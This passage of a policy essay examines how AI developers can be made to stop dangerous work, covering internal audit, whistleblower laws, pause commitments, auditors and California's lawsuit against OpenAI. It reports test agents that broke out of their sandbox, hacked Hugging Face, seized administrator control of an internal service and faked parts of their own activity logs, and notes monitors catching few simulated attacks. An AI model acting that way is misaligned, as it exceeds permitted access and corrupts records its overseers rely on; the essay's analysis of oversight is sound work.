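If Toner is right, OpenAI's directors relied on safety information from the person they were supposed to supervise. Occidental, the company that ran Piper Alpha, had a similar weakness. It controlled maintenance with written permits. The platform's lead safety operator monitored the permit system and reported no problems, and managers never checked it independently. According to the Center for Chemical Process Safety, they assumed they "knew that things were going all right", although a flaw in the same system had contributed to a worker's death the year before and a senior technician had raised concerns about it at a meeting at headquarters. Cullen recommended that operators regularly audit compliance with their own safety systems, the energy secretary told Parliament (Hansard, 1990).

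Jonas Schuett, a legal scholar who studies how AI companies govern themselves, proposes something similar for AI developers in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*. He borrows a model common in banking. The researchers and product managers who create a risk are responsible for controlling it. Risk and compliance specialists set the rules for those staff, advise them and challenge their decisions. Internal auditors check whether all of this is happening and report to the board, not to the chief executive.

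OpenAI ran hacking tests without monitoring them. An auditor could have found this gap in an afternoon by listing every risky run and asking which monitors covered it. Finding it would not have depended on an employee sending an awkward email or an executive taking that email seriously.

Schuett argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that auditors could find risk controls that do not work, give the board a more accurate picture of the danger, and offer whistleblowers somewhere to go. He concedes that this may not be enough. Many banks had auditors and risk departments before the 2008 financial crisis, and these did not prevent disaster. Few people understand frontier models well enough to audit them, and most of them build models for a living. Extra layers of oversight can also make each group careless because it expects the others to catch its mistakes. Auditors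 only inform the board, so they are of little use if the board cannot or will not order a stop.

The European Union has adopted part of this approach. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories agree to make named people responsible for overseeing, managing and checking the most serious risks.

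They also promise to promote a "healthy risk culture". The code's examples of signs of one include leaders setting the right tone, staff being able to challenge decisions about risk, and people who assess dangers having enough independence to do it honestly. Other signs are that staff use the internal reporting channels, managers act on the reports, and anonymous surveys show whether employees feel comfortable raising concerns.

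The surveys may be the most valuable item, because they can show whether a lack of complaints means that nothing is wrong or that staff are afraid to complain. But the code offers its indicators as examples, so a company can satisfy the measure in other ways, and it need not publish its staff's answers.

### Which warnings the law protects

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, but many of the dangers of AI involve nothing illegal. A few weeks earlier, the public had learned that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Altman said he was embarrassed by the clause, and the company dropped it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who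 signed the letter, had refused to sign the agreement when he left OpenAI.

The signatories asked companies to stop enforcing such agreements and to let staff take concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They also asked companies not to punish anyone who went public after other channels had failed. This last request is the hardest for a company to accept, because an employee who is wrong about the danger may still reveal valuable secrets. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and agreed that rigorous debate was important.

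California put some of these ideas into law. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to publish safety plans and forbids them to punish certain employees who report a danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and brief the company's officers and directors every quarter. These rules make it harder for a warning to get lost before it reaches the company's leaders. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

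SB 53 covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, though, so an ordinary engineer who discovers a danger may not qualify. Unless the employee is reporting a violation of the act itself, the danger must be specific and substantial and arise from a "catastrophic risk", meaning roughly that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The early warnings about OpenAI's test agents could have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, but it would have been hard to show at the time that a catastrophe of that size was likely.

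The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects a wider range of people, covering contractors, shareholders and former staff as well as employees. If a company punishes someone who has made a protected report, it has to prove that it had another good reason. People may go to the press if the authorities fail to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. Since August 2026, these protections have also covered reports of breaches of the AI Act. But they apply to reports of lawbreaking, so they may not cover a danger that is legal. It is also unclear how much they would help a researcher employed in San Francisco, where many of the people best placed to see a problem work.

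In May 2025, US Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. It would protect employees and contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if no one had broken the law. Anyone who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and later sue, and employment contracts could not waive these rights. The bill would close much of the gap that the 2024 letter described, at least for reports to the government or within the company. It had not become law by the end of 2025.

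None of these measures clearly protects a conversation with an independent evaluator such as METR. Outside researchers can often understand a technical warning better than a state official can, but they may also learn trade secrets.

### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

OpenAI confirmed on 1 October 2026 that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. It said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). Balesni and Korbak had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR.

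A week later the researchers gave their own accounts. Korbak wrote that the company had told him it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR, but that it had not said what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job", he added, in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed he was really dismissed for spending months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

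Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, implying that he had leaked company secrets, which he denied. According to the researchers' letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed the company had dismissed all three researchers "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation" (quoted in Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

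Wang, by contrast, wrote that OpenAI had dismissed her over access to an executive's email. She said she had once needed the inbox for her work and could not get the IT department to remove her access afterwards, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

OpenAI denied retaliating. In a statement on 9 October, its research leaders said an investigation had found a "significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", and that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They also said OpenAI had championed the three researchers' voices, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. OpenAI told NPR, in a report carried by KJZZ, that each of the three had violated its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with the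 outside evaluator. METR declined to comment.

The public evidence does not settle who is right. OpenAI has not described the breaches, which is normal for an employer, but it means outsiders cannot check its account. The researchers have published their recollections of what the company told them, and they may not know everything the investigation found. Both sides could be partly right, because a company can find a real breach of policy and then treat it more harshly because the person has been a nuisance. SB 53's burden of proof is designed for such cases, but it would protect the researchers' warnings to their own managers more readily than anything they said to METR.

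The dismissals could discourage warnings even if OpenAI acted fairly. The researchers wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. A safety researcher who cannot tell which conversation with METR broke the rules is safest avoiding all of them. OpenAI could reduce this fear without discussing anyone's employment by publishing clear rules on what staff may tell an outside evaluator. It says it strongly agrees with the researchers' recommendations, including that it should keep working with outside evaluators. It also says it was finalising contracts to bring them into the company.

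The researchers addressed their letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, among others. The committee's members could read the investigation's file without making it public. They have a strong reason to read it, because they can halt a release only if somebody tells them what is wrong with it.

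## Can leaders be bound in advance, and can stopping be made cheaper?

A board committee that hears of a danger in time still has to decide whether to stop at the moment when stopping would cost the company most. Leaders could instead decide in advance, before anything is at stake. In an if-then commitment, a developer publicly promises to take a stated measure, such as pausing, if a model reaches a stated level of danger. Developers can make this promise easily because it requires almost nothing of them until a model reaches that level. Keeping it is hard because the abilities that make a model dangerous, such as finding flaws in software or doing research unaided, are largely the ones that make it valuable.

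### How costly breaking a promise has to be

The invented plant from the opening section would lose its owner 50 million by stopping. By carrying on, the owner expects to lose only 20 million, its share of the harm from an accident, so it carries on. Suppose it had promised to stop, and that breaking the promise would cost it a penalty *F* in fines, lost customers or departing staff. It now stops only if

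*s* × *p* × *H* + *F* > *K*

With these numbers, 20 million plus the penalty must exceed 50 million, so the penalty must be more than 30 million. A smaller penalty would cost the company money without changing what it does.

The penalty can also be too large. If the chance of an accident were 0.3%, the plant should keep running, but a penalty above 44 million would make the company stop. A penalty of 42 million would be ideal, because the company would stop exactly when the expected harm exceeded the 80 million that stopping costs everyone.

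Real penalties are often weaker than they look. If the company thinks there is only a 50% chance that anyone will notice the breach, the penalty has to exceed 60 million. If it can rewrite the promise instead of breaking it, it risks only embarrassment. The system may also become more valuable, and if stopping came to cost 500 million, the penalty would have to exceed 480 million. A small company can therefore make a promise sincerely and find a few years later that the penalty is too small to make it keep the promise.

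### What Anthropic promised and what it promises now

Anthropic was the first AI company to publish a policy of this kind. In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety measures fell behind its ability to build them. Anthropic added that other companies' dangerous models would not make its own acceptable. The main exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state close to causing a global catastrophe. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause.

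The second version, from October 2024, had a much wider exception. If another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", according to a footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. In the main text, Anthropic still promised to pause training if security was not ready.

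In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the general promise to pause. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, adding that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all its researchers or double the pace of AI progress:

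- If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will delay until its own are at least as good.

In other cases, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment". So it has not committed to delay in a close race with a careless rival, when the pressure to continue would be greatest. Anthropic also judges for itself which case applies.

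Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite. Danger thresholds had proved harder to recognise than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but neither those tests nor a long laboratory trial showed that the risk was high. Governments had acted more slowly than it hoped. One company might also be unable to put some safeguards for later models in place alone, since the research organisation RAND considers full protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". The policy itself relies mainly on the race argument, which is that if only careful companies paused, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

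Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, agree that this problem is real, but they still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. This is because a pause would have shown the world that the company took the danger seriously, and reporting that the risk is too high while carrying on will not have the same effect. But they also fault the old policy for giving a company a reason not to admit that a model has crossed a threshold, since admitting it would mean a costly pause. They conclude that an honest weaker policy is better than a strict one nobody would follow.

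That fault is real, but it could also be a reason to let someone outside the company decide when a model has crossed the threshold, in which case Anthropic could have kept the pause.

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its word, and that some now give no weight to any developer's safety promises. The policy's 2023 text supports these critics, since it ruled out using rivals' models as an excuse. In Anthropic's defence, it had always said it would revise the policy, and the promise had been conditional since 2024. But the condition was in a footnote, which few people read, and Williams and Freund note that Anthropic did not correct the impression that the promise was binding.

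The new policy does add some constraints. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If its case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that rivals already pose, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the report. Anthropic also sets public, non-binding safety goals. It finished one, an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026).

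### A pause that no rule required

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had pushed back its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it could grow if progress was unsatisfactory by January. Accounts differ on what Anthropic delayed. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes a delay to training, while *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a delay to public release and limits on employees' use.

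The company's shares, which had begun trading that month, rose by about 7% when the market opened. This suggests that investors did not expect the six-week delay to cost Anthropic much, though one morning's trading is weak evidence. The announcement also supports the company's claim that it can still choose to pause. It is weaker evidence of what Anthropic would do if a long pause put it behind its rivals. Outsiders also cannot verify the delay, because they never saw the original schedule.

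In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a general pause in AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Anthropic will try a wait of only 14 days.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the clauses on rivals

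OpenAI's first safety policy, from 2023, allowed further work on a model only if its risk, after safeguards, was "high" or lower. The next version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets a "Critical" level for each of three kinds of danger. If a model reaches that level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, this rule would let OpenAI resume once it had described the safeguards, without putting them in place. But another part of the policy requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development.

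OpenAI also wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall danger. It would also keep its safeguards more protective. These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's footnote, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared.

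OpenAI's pause over GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 was the first real test of this promise. The pause covered a significant number of projects, but not the Astra training and testing that already met the tougher security rules, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Amelia Glaese, who leads OpenAI's safety research, said staff would be unable to proceed for "as long as it takes", according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

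This is probably the best evidence that a threshold set in advance can slow a developer down, although the Hugging Face break-in had also given OpenAI a reason to pause. OpenAI was rewriting the policy as its models approached or crossed the thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The company said it was applying tougher safeguards, so the revision may make the policy stricter. But a company that can rewrite a rule just as the rule starts to constrain it could also weaken the rule.

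In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind said that if a model reached a warning threshold before safeguards were ready, it would pause further deployment or development, or take additional precautions. In the February 2025 version, it warned that its adoption of these measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Between October 2024 and April 2025, all three companies added clauses about their rivals' behaviour to their policies. Each clause is defensible by itself, but they are more worrying together because each company that loosens its safeguards gives the other two a reason to do the same.

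The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of July 2026 found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated commitments to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported that seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, mostly from public documents, and that five of the companies also answered a survey. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Mistral replied that the method penalises companies that let customers download models and add their own safety controls.

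The institute is not neutral. It organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and several of its reviewers share its concerns. Its grades therefore depend on debatable judgements about what a company should do. Its finding about pauses is easier to check, and Anthropic's own documents confirm it. The case against OpenAI is less clear, because OpenAI kept a halt clause and has at least partly acted on the clause.

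### Pausing together

A company that pauses alone may lose customers to competitors, but it loses far fewer if they pause too. Suppose stopping alone would cost the plant owner 50 million, of which 35 million is business that would go to rivals. If the rivals stopped too, the cost would fall to 15 million. That is less than the 20 million the owner expects to lose by carrying on, so it would stop even without the threat of a penalty.

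Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett developed this idea for AI in *Coordinated pausing* (2023). Developers would test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause some of its work and tell the others, who would pause related work. They would then study the danger, add safeguards, and resume only after meeting agreed safety conditions. The paper describes four ways to organise this: developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement, hire the same auditor and promise to act on its findings, or be required by law to pause.

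An agreement among AI companies to hold back their best models might be illegal. Competition law forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, because customers end up with less choice and higher prices. A good motive might not be a defense. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that competition would endanger public safety.

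A shared auditor would reduce direct contact between rivals, but an agreement among them to obey it could still fall under competition law. Companies could ask competition authorities for their view beforehand. A narrow pause with a clear end would be easier to defend than an open-ended one. Conditional promises like Anthropic's carry less legal risk because each company makes its own, but they are also weaker because every company may wait for convincing evidence that the others have acted.

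### Making it cheaper to stop

Even with no penalty, the plant's owner would stop if stopping cost it less than 20 million instead of 50 million. For an AI developer, much of the cost comes from customers who have built their own products on a model and may leave if it disappears. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) points out that in some industries a sudden withdrawal could even cause deaths. It recommends preparing a range of smaller measures, so that a developer does not have to choose between doing nothing and shutting the model down. The developer could block certain users, limit how many requests each user makes, filter dangerous answers, remove the model's access to tools or forbid high-risk uses.

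In one of their invented cases, a company lets users send a model many more requests per hour. People then use the model to run agents that steal trade secrets and undermine a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for almost everyone but exempts approved customers such as emergency services. It contacts other critical customers to help them switch to another system. Months later, after finding the attackers, it lifts the limit. The company can act quickly because it already has a plan for this kind of misuse.

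O'Brien and colleagues also advise developers to agree with customers in advance that the developer may restrict a model, and to arrange fallbacks for those customers. A fallback reduces the harm that stopping would do to the public as well as the developer's own losses, so stopping becomes the right choice more often.

Anthropic's earlier policies included some of these preparations. In 2023 it promised that its partners would keep their existing models during a pause. By 2025 it had promised to replace a withdrawn model with a weaker one if necessary, and to rehearse pausing training and restricting access in an emergency. The current policy omits these promises. Anthropic may still rehearse privately, but outsiders have less reason to expect it. The current policy also omits the 2023 promise to manage its finances so that it could pause, even though Anthropic must now pay its cloud providers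 large sums whether or not it pauses.

In November 2026 OpenAI published a speed target, saying it could stop its research models' output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026). This would be a large improvement on September's failed automatic shutdown, but only regular drills can show whether it works under pressure.

More selective controls would make a false alarm less disruptive. A product from the software company MuleSoft lets an operator halt one request, one agent or a customer's whole account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. Staff who can stop one suspicious agent have less reason to hesitate than staff who must shut down everyone's work. But staff also need to know that something is wrong, and in one Anthropic test, monitors reliably caught only 8 of 40 simulated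 attacks.

### PG&E's power cuts

The Californian power company Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) shows what can happen when a company suddenly has strong reasons to stop but has not made stopping less disruptive. On 8 November 2018 a worn hook broke on one of its transmission towers, and the line it held started the Camp Fire. The fire killed 85 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise. PG&E had warned customers that it might cut their power that day, but decided that the weather did not meet its criteria for a shutoff. Even if it had gone ahead, the shutoff would not have covered high-voltage lines like the one that failed.

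PG&E had made its first large safety shutoff only weeks earlier, cutting power to about 60,000 homes and businesses. In October 2019 it cut off more than 700,000, leaving over two million people without power, and later that month it cut off more than 900,000.

The outages did serious harm. People who depended on electrical medical equipment had to find another source of power or leave home. Schools and businesses closed, and food spoiled. In Marin County more than half the mobile phone sites failed during one shutoff, making it harder for people to receive fire warnings. PG&E's website crashed when customers tried to find out if they would lose power. Michael Wara, a climate policy researcher at Stanford University, estimated that the first big October outage could cost the economy as much as $2.5 billion. The state's utilities regulator later penalised PG&E $106 million for how it handled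 the shutoffs, including its failure to warn roughly 50,000 customers.

Liability explains much of the change. California courts can make a utility pay for property its equipment burns, even if the utility was not careless. PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019, facing an estimated $30 billion in claims from several years of fires, and in 2020 it pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over the Camp Fire. It paid far less for outages. After pressure from the governor, it gave households a $100 credit for the first big shutoff, and in 2023 the California Supreme Court blocked a lawsuit seeking damages for the 2019 shutoffs. Like a plant owner who is liable only for accidents, PG&E therefore had a reason to shut off power too readily.

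Nobody knows exactly how many fires the shutoffs prevented. After the first big October outage, PG&E found more than 100 instances of wind damage, some of which might have started fires if the lines had been live. But a partial shutdown protects people only if it includes the equipment that could start a fire. On 23 October 2019, PG&E cut power to local lines in Sonoma County but left a high-voltage line running. That line started the Kincade Fire, which destroyed more than 370 buildings.

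PG&E then made its shutoffs less disruptive. It installed switches that could isolate smaller areas, added weather stations to judge the danger more precisely, and brought in generators to power some towns. It cut off about two million homes and businesses in 2019, roughly 650,000 in 2020 and 80,000 in 2021, counting a customer again each time it lost power. Milder weather explains part of the drop. If PG&E had installed the switches earlier, many of the people it cut off in 2019 might have kept their power.

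## Can outsiders force a stop?

PG&E began cutting power on windy days largely because California's courts could make it pay for fires. AI developers may face similar pressure from regulators, auditors, accident investigators and judges. So far the US government is the only outsider known to have made a leading developer withdraw a model, when it used export controls against Fable 5 in June 2026. Congress has not passed a general AI safety law that the government could have used instead.

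### What the AI laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) protects some whistleblowers and requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A company that breaks its framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million, so a promise to pause is partly enforceable if the framework contains it. But the company can rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The penalty is also small for a company like OpenAI, which takes in $1 million about every ten minutes at its present revenue.

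In February, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking the act with its latest release, which OpenAI denied. The group could not take its claim to court, because only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty.

Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm, such as an injury after a developer loses control of a model. The fourth occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

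State officials decided that the break-in at Hugging Face fitted none of these. One told a hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local (2026). KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the act excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. The exclusion seems narrower than that, since it covers tests designed to elicit deception. OpenAI's tests were designed to measure hacking, and some of the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. The state might therefore have had a case, though it would also have had to show the higher risk of catastrophe.

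*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later rules. Strict rules written too early could lock in bad policy, and waiting too long could leave people exposed. The plan is reasonable only if serious incidents are reported, and SB 53 did not require anyone to report the best-known incident of 2026. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the act.

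New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will require independent audits from the start of 2027. Both laws otherwise follow California's SB 53 in relying on disclosure backed by penalties. SB 53 gives no one the power to halt a model. It also doesn't require developers to be able to shut one down, as California State Assembly staff pointed out when the bill was a draft.

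The EU's AI Act goes further. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents without undue delay. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, which for OpenAI would be about $1.5 billion. But this power covers models on the European market, so it probably would not have applied to the unreleased prototype behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion.

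### California's proposed shutdown power

In 2024, California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and a "kill switch" for the largest developers' models and made those developers more clearly liable for harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after several of them fought it, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

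OpenAI had opposed that bill, but in August 2026 it asked California to require monitoring of models during training and testing, as Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported. Newsom also changed his position, and in September he signed two laws on independent AI auditors and asked a group of experts to study a shutdown power.

The experts published their recommendations on 18 November. Under them, the state could order an immediate shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Developers would have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down. The state could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors, according to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). None of this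 is law yet, and legislators cannot introduce bills until 7 December.

The experts would also cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, which might do more good than the shutdown power. OpenAI began stopping its tests once it investigated the alert of 19 July, so an order to stop would have added little by then. Nobody had understood the earlier signs. On 5 July, OpenAI's staff found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. If the law had required OpenAI to report this, a 15-day deadline would have expired on 20 July, a week after the break-in at Hugging Face, and a 48-hour deadline on 7 July, the day the tests resumed. An official reading the report would still have needed to see why it was alarming, which OpenAI's own staff had not.

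A state might also be reluctant to use its power. California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. The ministry that regulated Fukushima had a similar conflict of interest.

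Officials without such a power can only ask a company to stop. After the break-in, 15 state attorneys general called on OpenAI to stop the tests that had led to it until the company could show they were safe, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026). Their request put the burden of proof on OpenAI, but the company was free to refuse.

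### Auditors and resident inspectors

An outside auditor can check things that a company would not publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines such an audit as rigorous verification of a developer's safety and security claims by a third party with deep access to non-public information. It calls for auditors to examine the whole company, including its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. Tests of OpenAI's released products, for example, could not have revealed that the company ran hacking tests without its usual monitors.

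Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues want leading developers to reach the second level soon, where auditors see more and take less on trust. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company, but nobody yet has the methods for the top two levels. Audit conclusions would expire automatically when the facts behind them changed, since a model can change within days.

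The outside inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in is an example of current practice. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI set the period to examine as 26 June to 13 July, though almost all the transcripts the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. The inquiry's scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, the company's own investigation and its planned repairs.

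Within those limits, OpenAI gave the investigators more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. It invited them back twice, once to fill gaps they had pointed out in the data. The material was too much to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except the general scope and terms of the inquiry, and it limited direct quotation of the agents' reasoning to 30 passages. METR said OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000.

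METR depends on good relationships with AI companies, and it worried that its report might discourage them from inviting outsiders in again. It says this affected some judgements in drafting and editing, though it stands by its conclusions. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, later told California senators that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers. California's experts suggest that the state should license auditors and consider assigning them to companies, so that a developer could not choose a lenient one.

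The inquiry established in detail what the agents had done, but its terms did not let it determine who at OpenAI had approved the restart of 7 July, or why. It did not begin until 29 July, more than two weeks after the break-in.

The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, avoids arriving late by stationing its own inspectors at every American nuclear plant. They work there daily, can enter almost any area without an escort, and move on after several years so that they don't grow too close to the staff. They report any danger they find to the NRC, which can order a shutdown. A similar inspector at OpenAI could have asked on 27 June why the hacking tests were still running.

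Davis-Besse had resident inspectors too, but they could not see the reactor's lid while the reactor ran, and acid ate through it for years. An inspector at an AI company would instead have access to far more logs than anyone could read. The work would also need people whom the developers would like to hire. California is studying on-site auditors, but the state has until May 2027 to publish its criteria for approving organisations that verify AI systems, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026).

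### Investigating AI incidents like air crashes

When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates even if the airline objects. The board can demand documents and testimony. It publishes its findings and recommends changes, but it does not regulate or fine anyone. Federal law also bars people who sue for damages from using the board's conclusions about the cause as evidence, so companies have somewhat less reason to withhold facts.

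The United States has no equivalent of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) for AI. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymised yearly summary of incident reports, but the public has no right to see the reports themselves. An NTSB report names the aircraft and the part that failed, so other airlines can check their own fleets. Something similar happened informally in AI in July, when OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests.

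An AI board with the NTSB's powers could have questioned the OpenAI staff who handled the June and July alerts, but it could not have stopped the tests. The NTSB only makes recommendations, which the FAA may reject. Full NTSB investigations often take a year or more, and a developer would have replaced its models several times by then, so an AI board would have to publish early findings within weeks. It would also need companies to report incidents. An aircraft crash is obvious, but Hugging Face might never have learned whose agents had attacked it if OpenAI had kept quiet.

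### California's case against OpenAI

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, though not under SB 53. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), his complaint alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about the safety of its testing and letting its agents into other organisations' systems. It also alleges that the testing was a public nuisance, meaning something that harms or endangers a whole community.

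Bonta called the break-in "the predictable result of an internal culture" that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company reported these incidents itself, and the figure is not a count of confirmed attacks. The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

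OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

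The allegation about culture will probably be the hardest to prove. Eighty losses of control could come from a reckless company or from one that runs a great many tests and searches its records carefully. The emails in which executives reportedly answered safety concerns with release dates are better evidence. A lawsuit can compel OpenAI to produce more documents like these, much as the sub-postmasters' case brought Horizon's faults into court.

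California wants a court order requiring OpenAI to monitor its tests and secure its test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). It also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and pay $2,500 per violation. Counting each of 80 incidents once against each of the two named defendants would bring the penalties to $400,000, though a court might count differently. The order would matter much more than the penalties, because it could in effect halt any test that didn't meet its conditions. But the state sued four months after the Hugging Face break-in, and a final judgment could take years.

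### When the harm is too large to pay for

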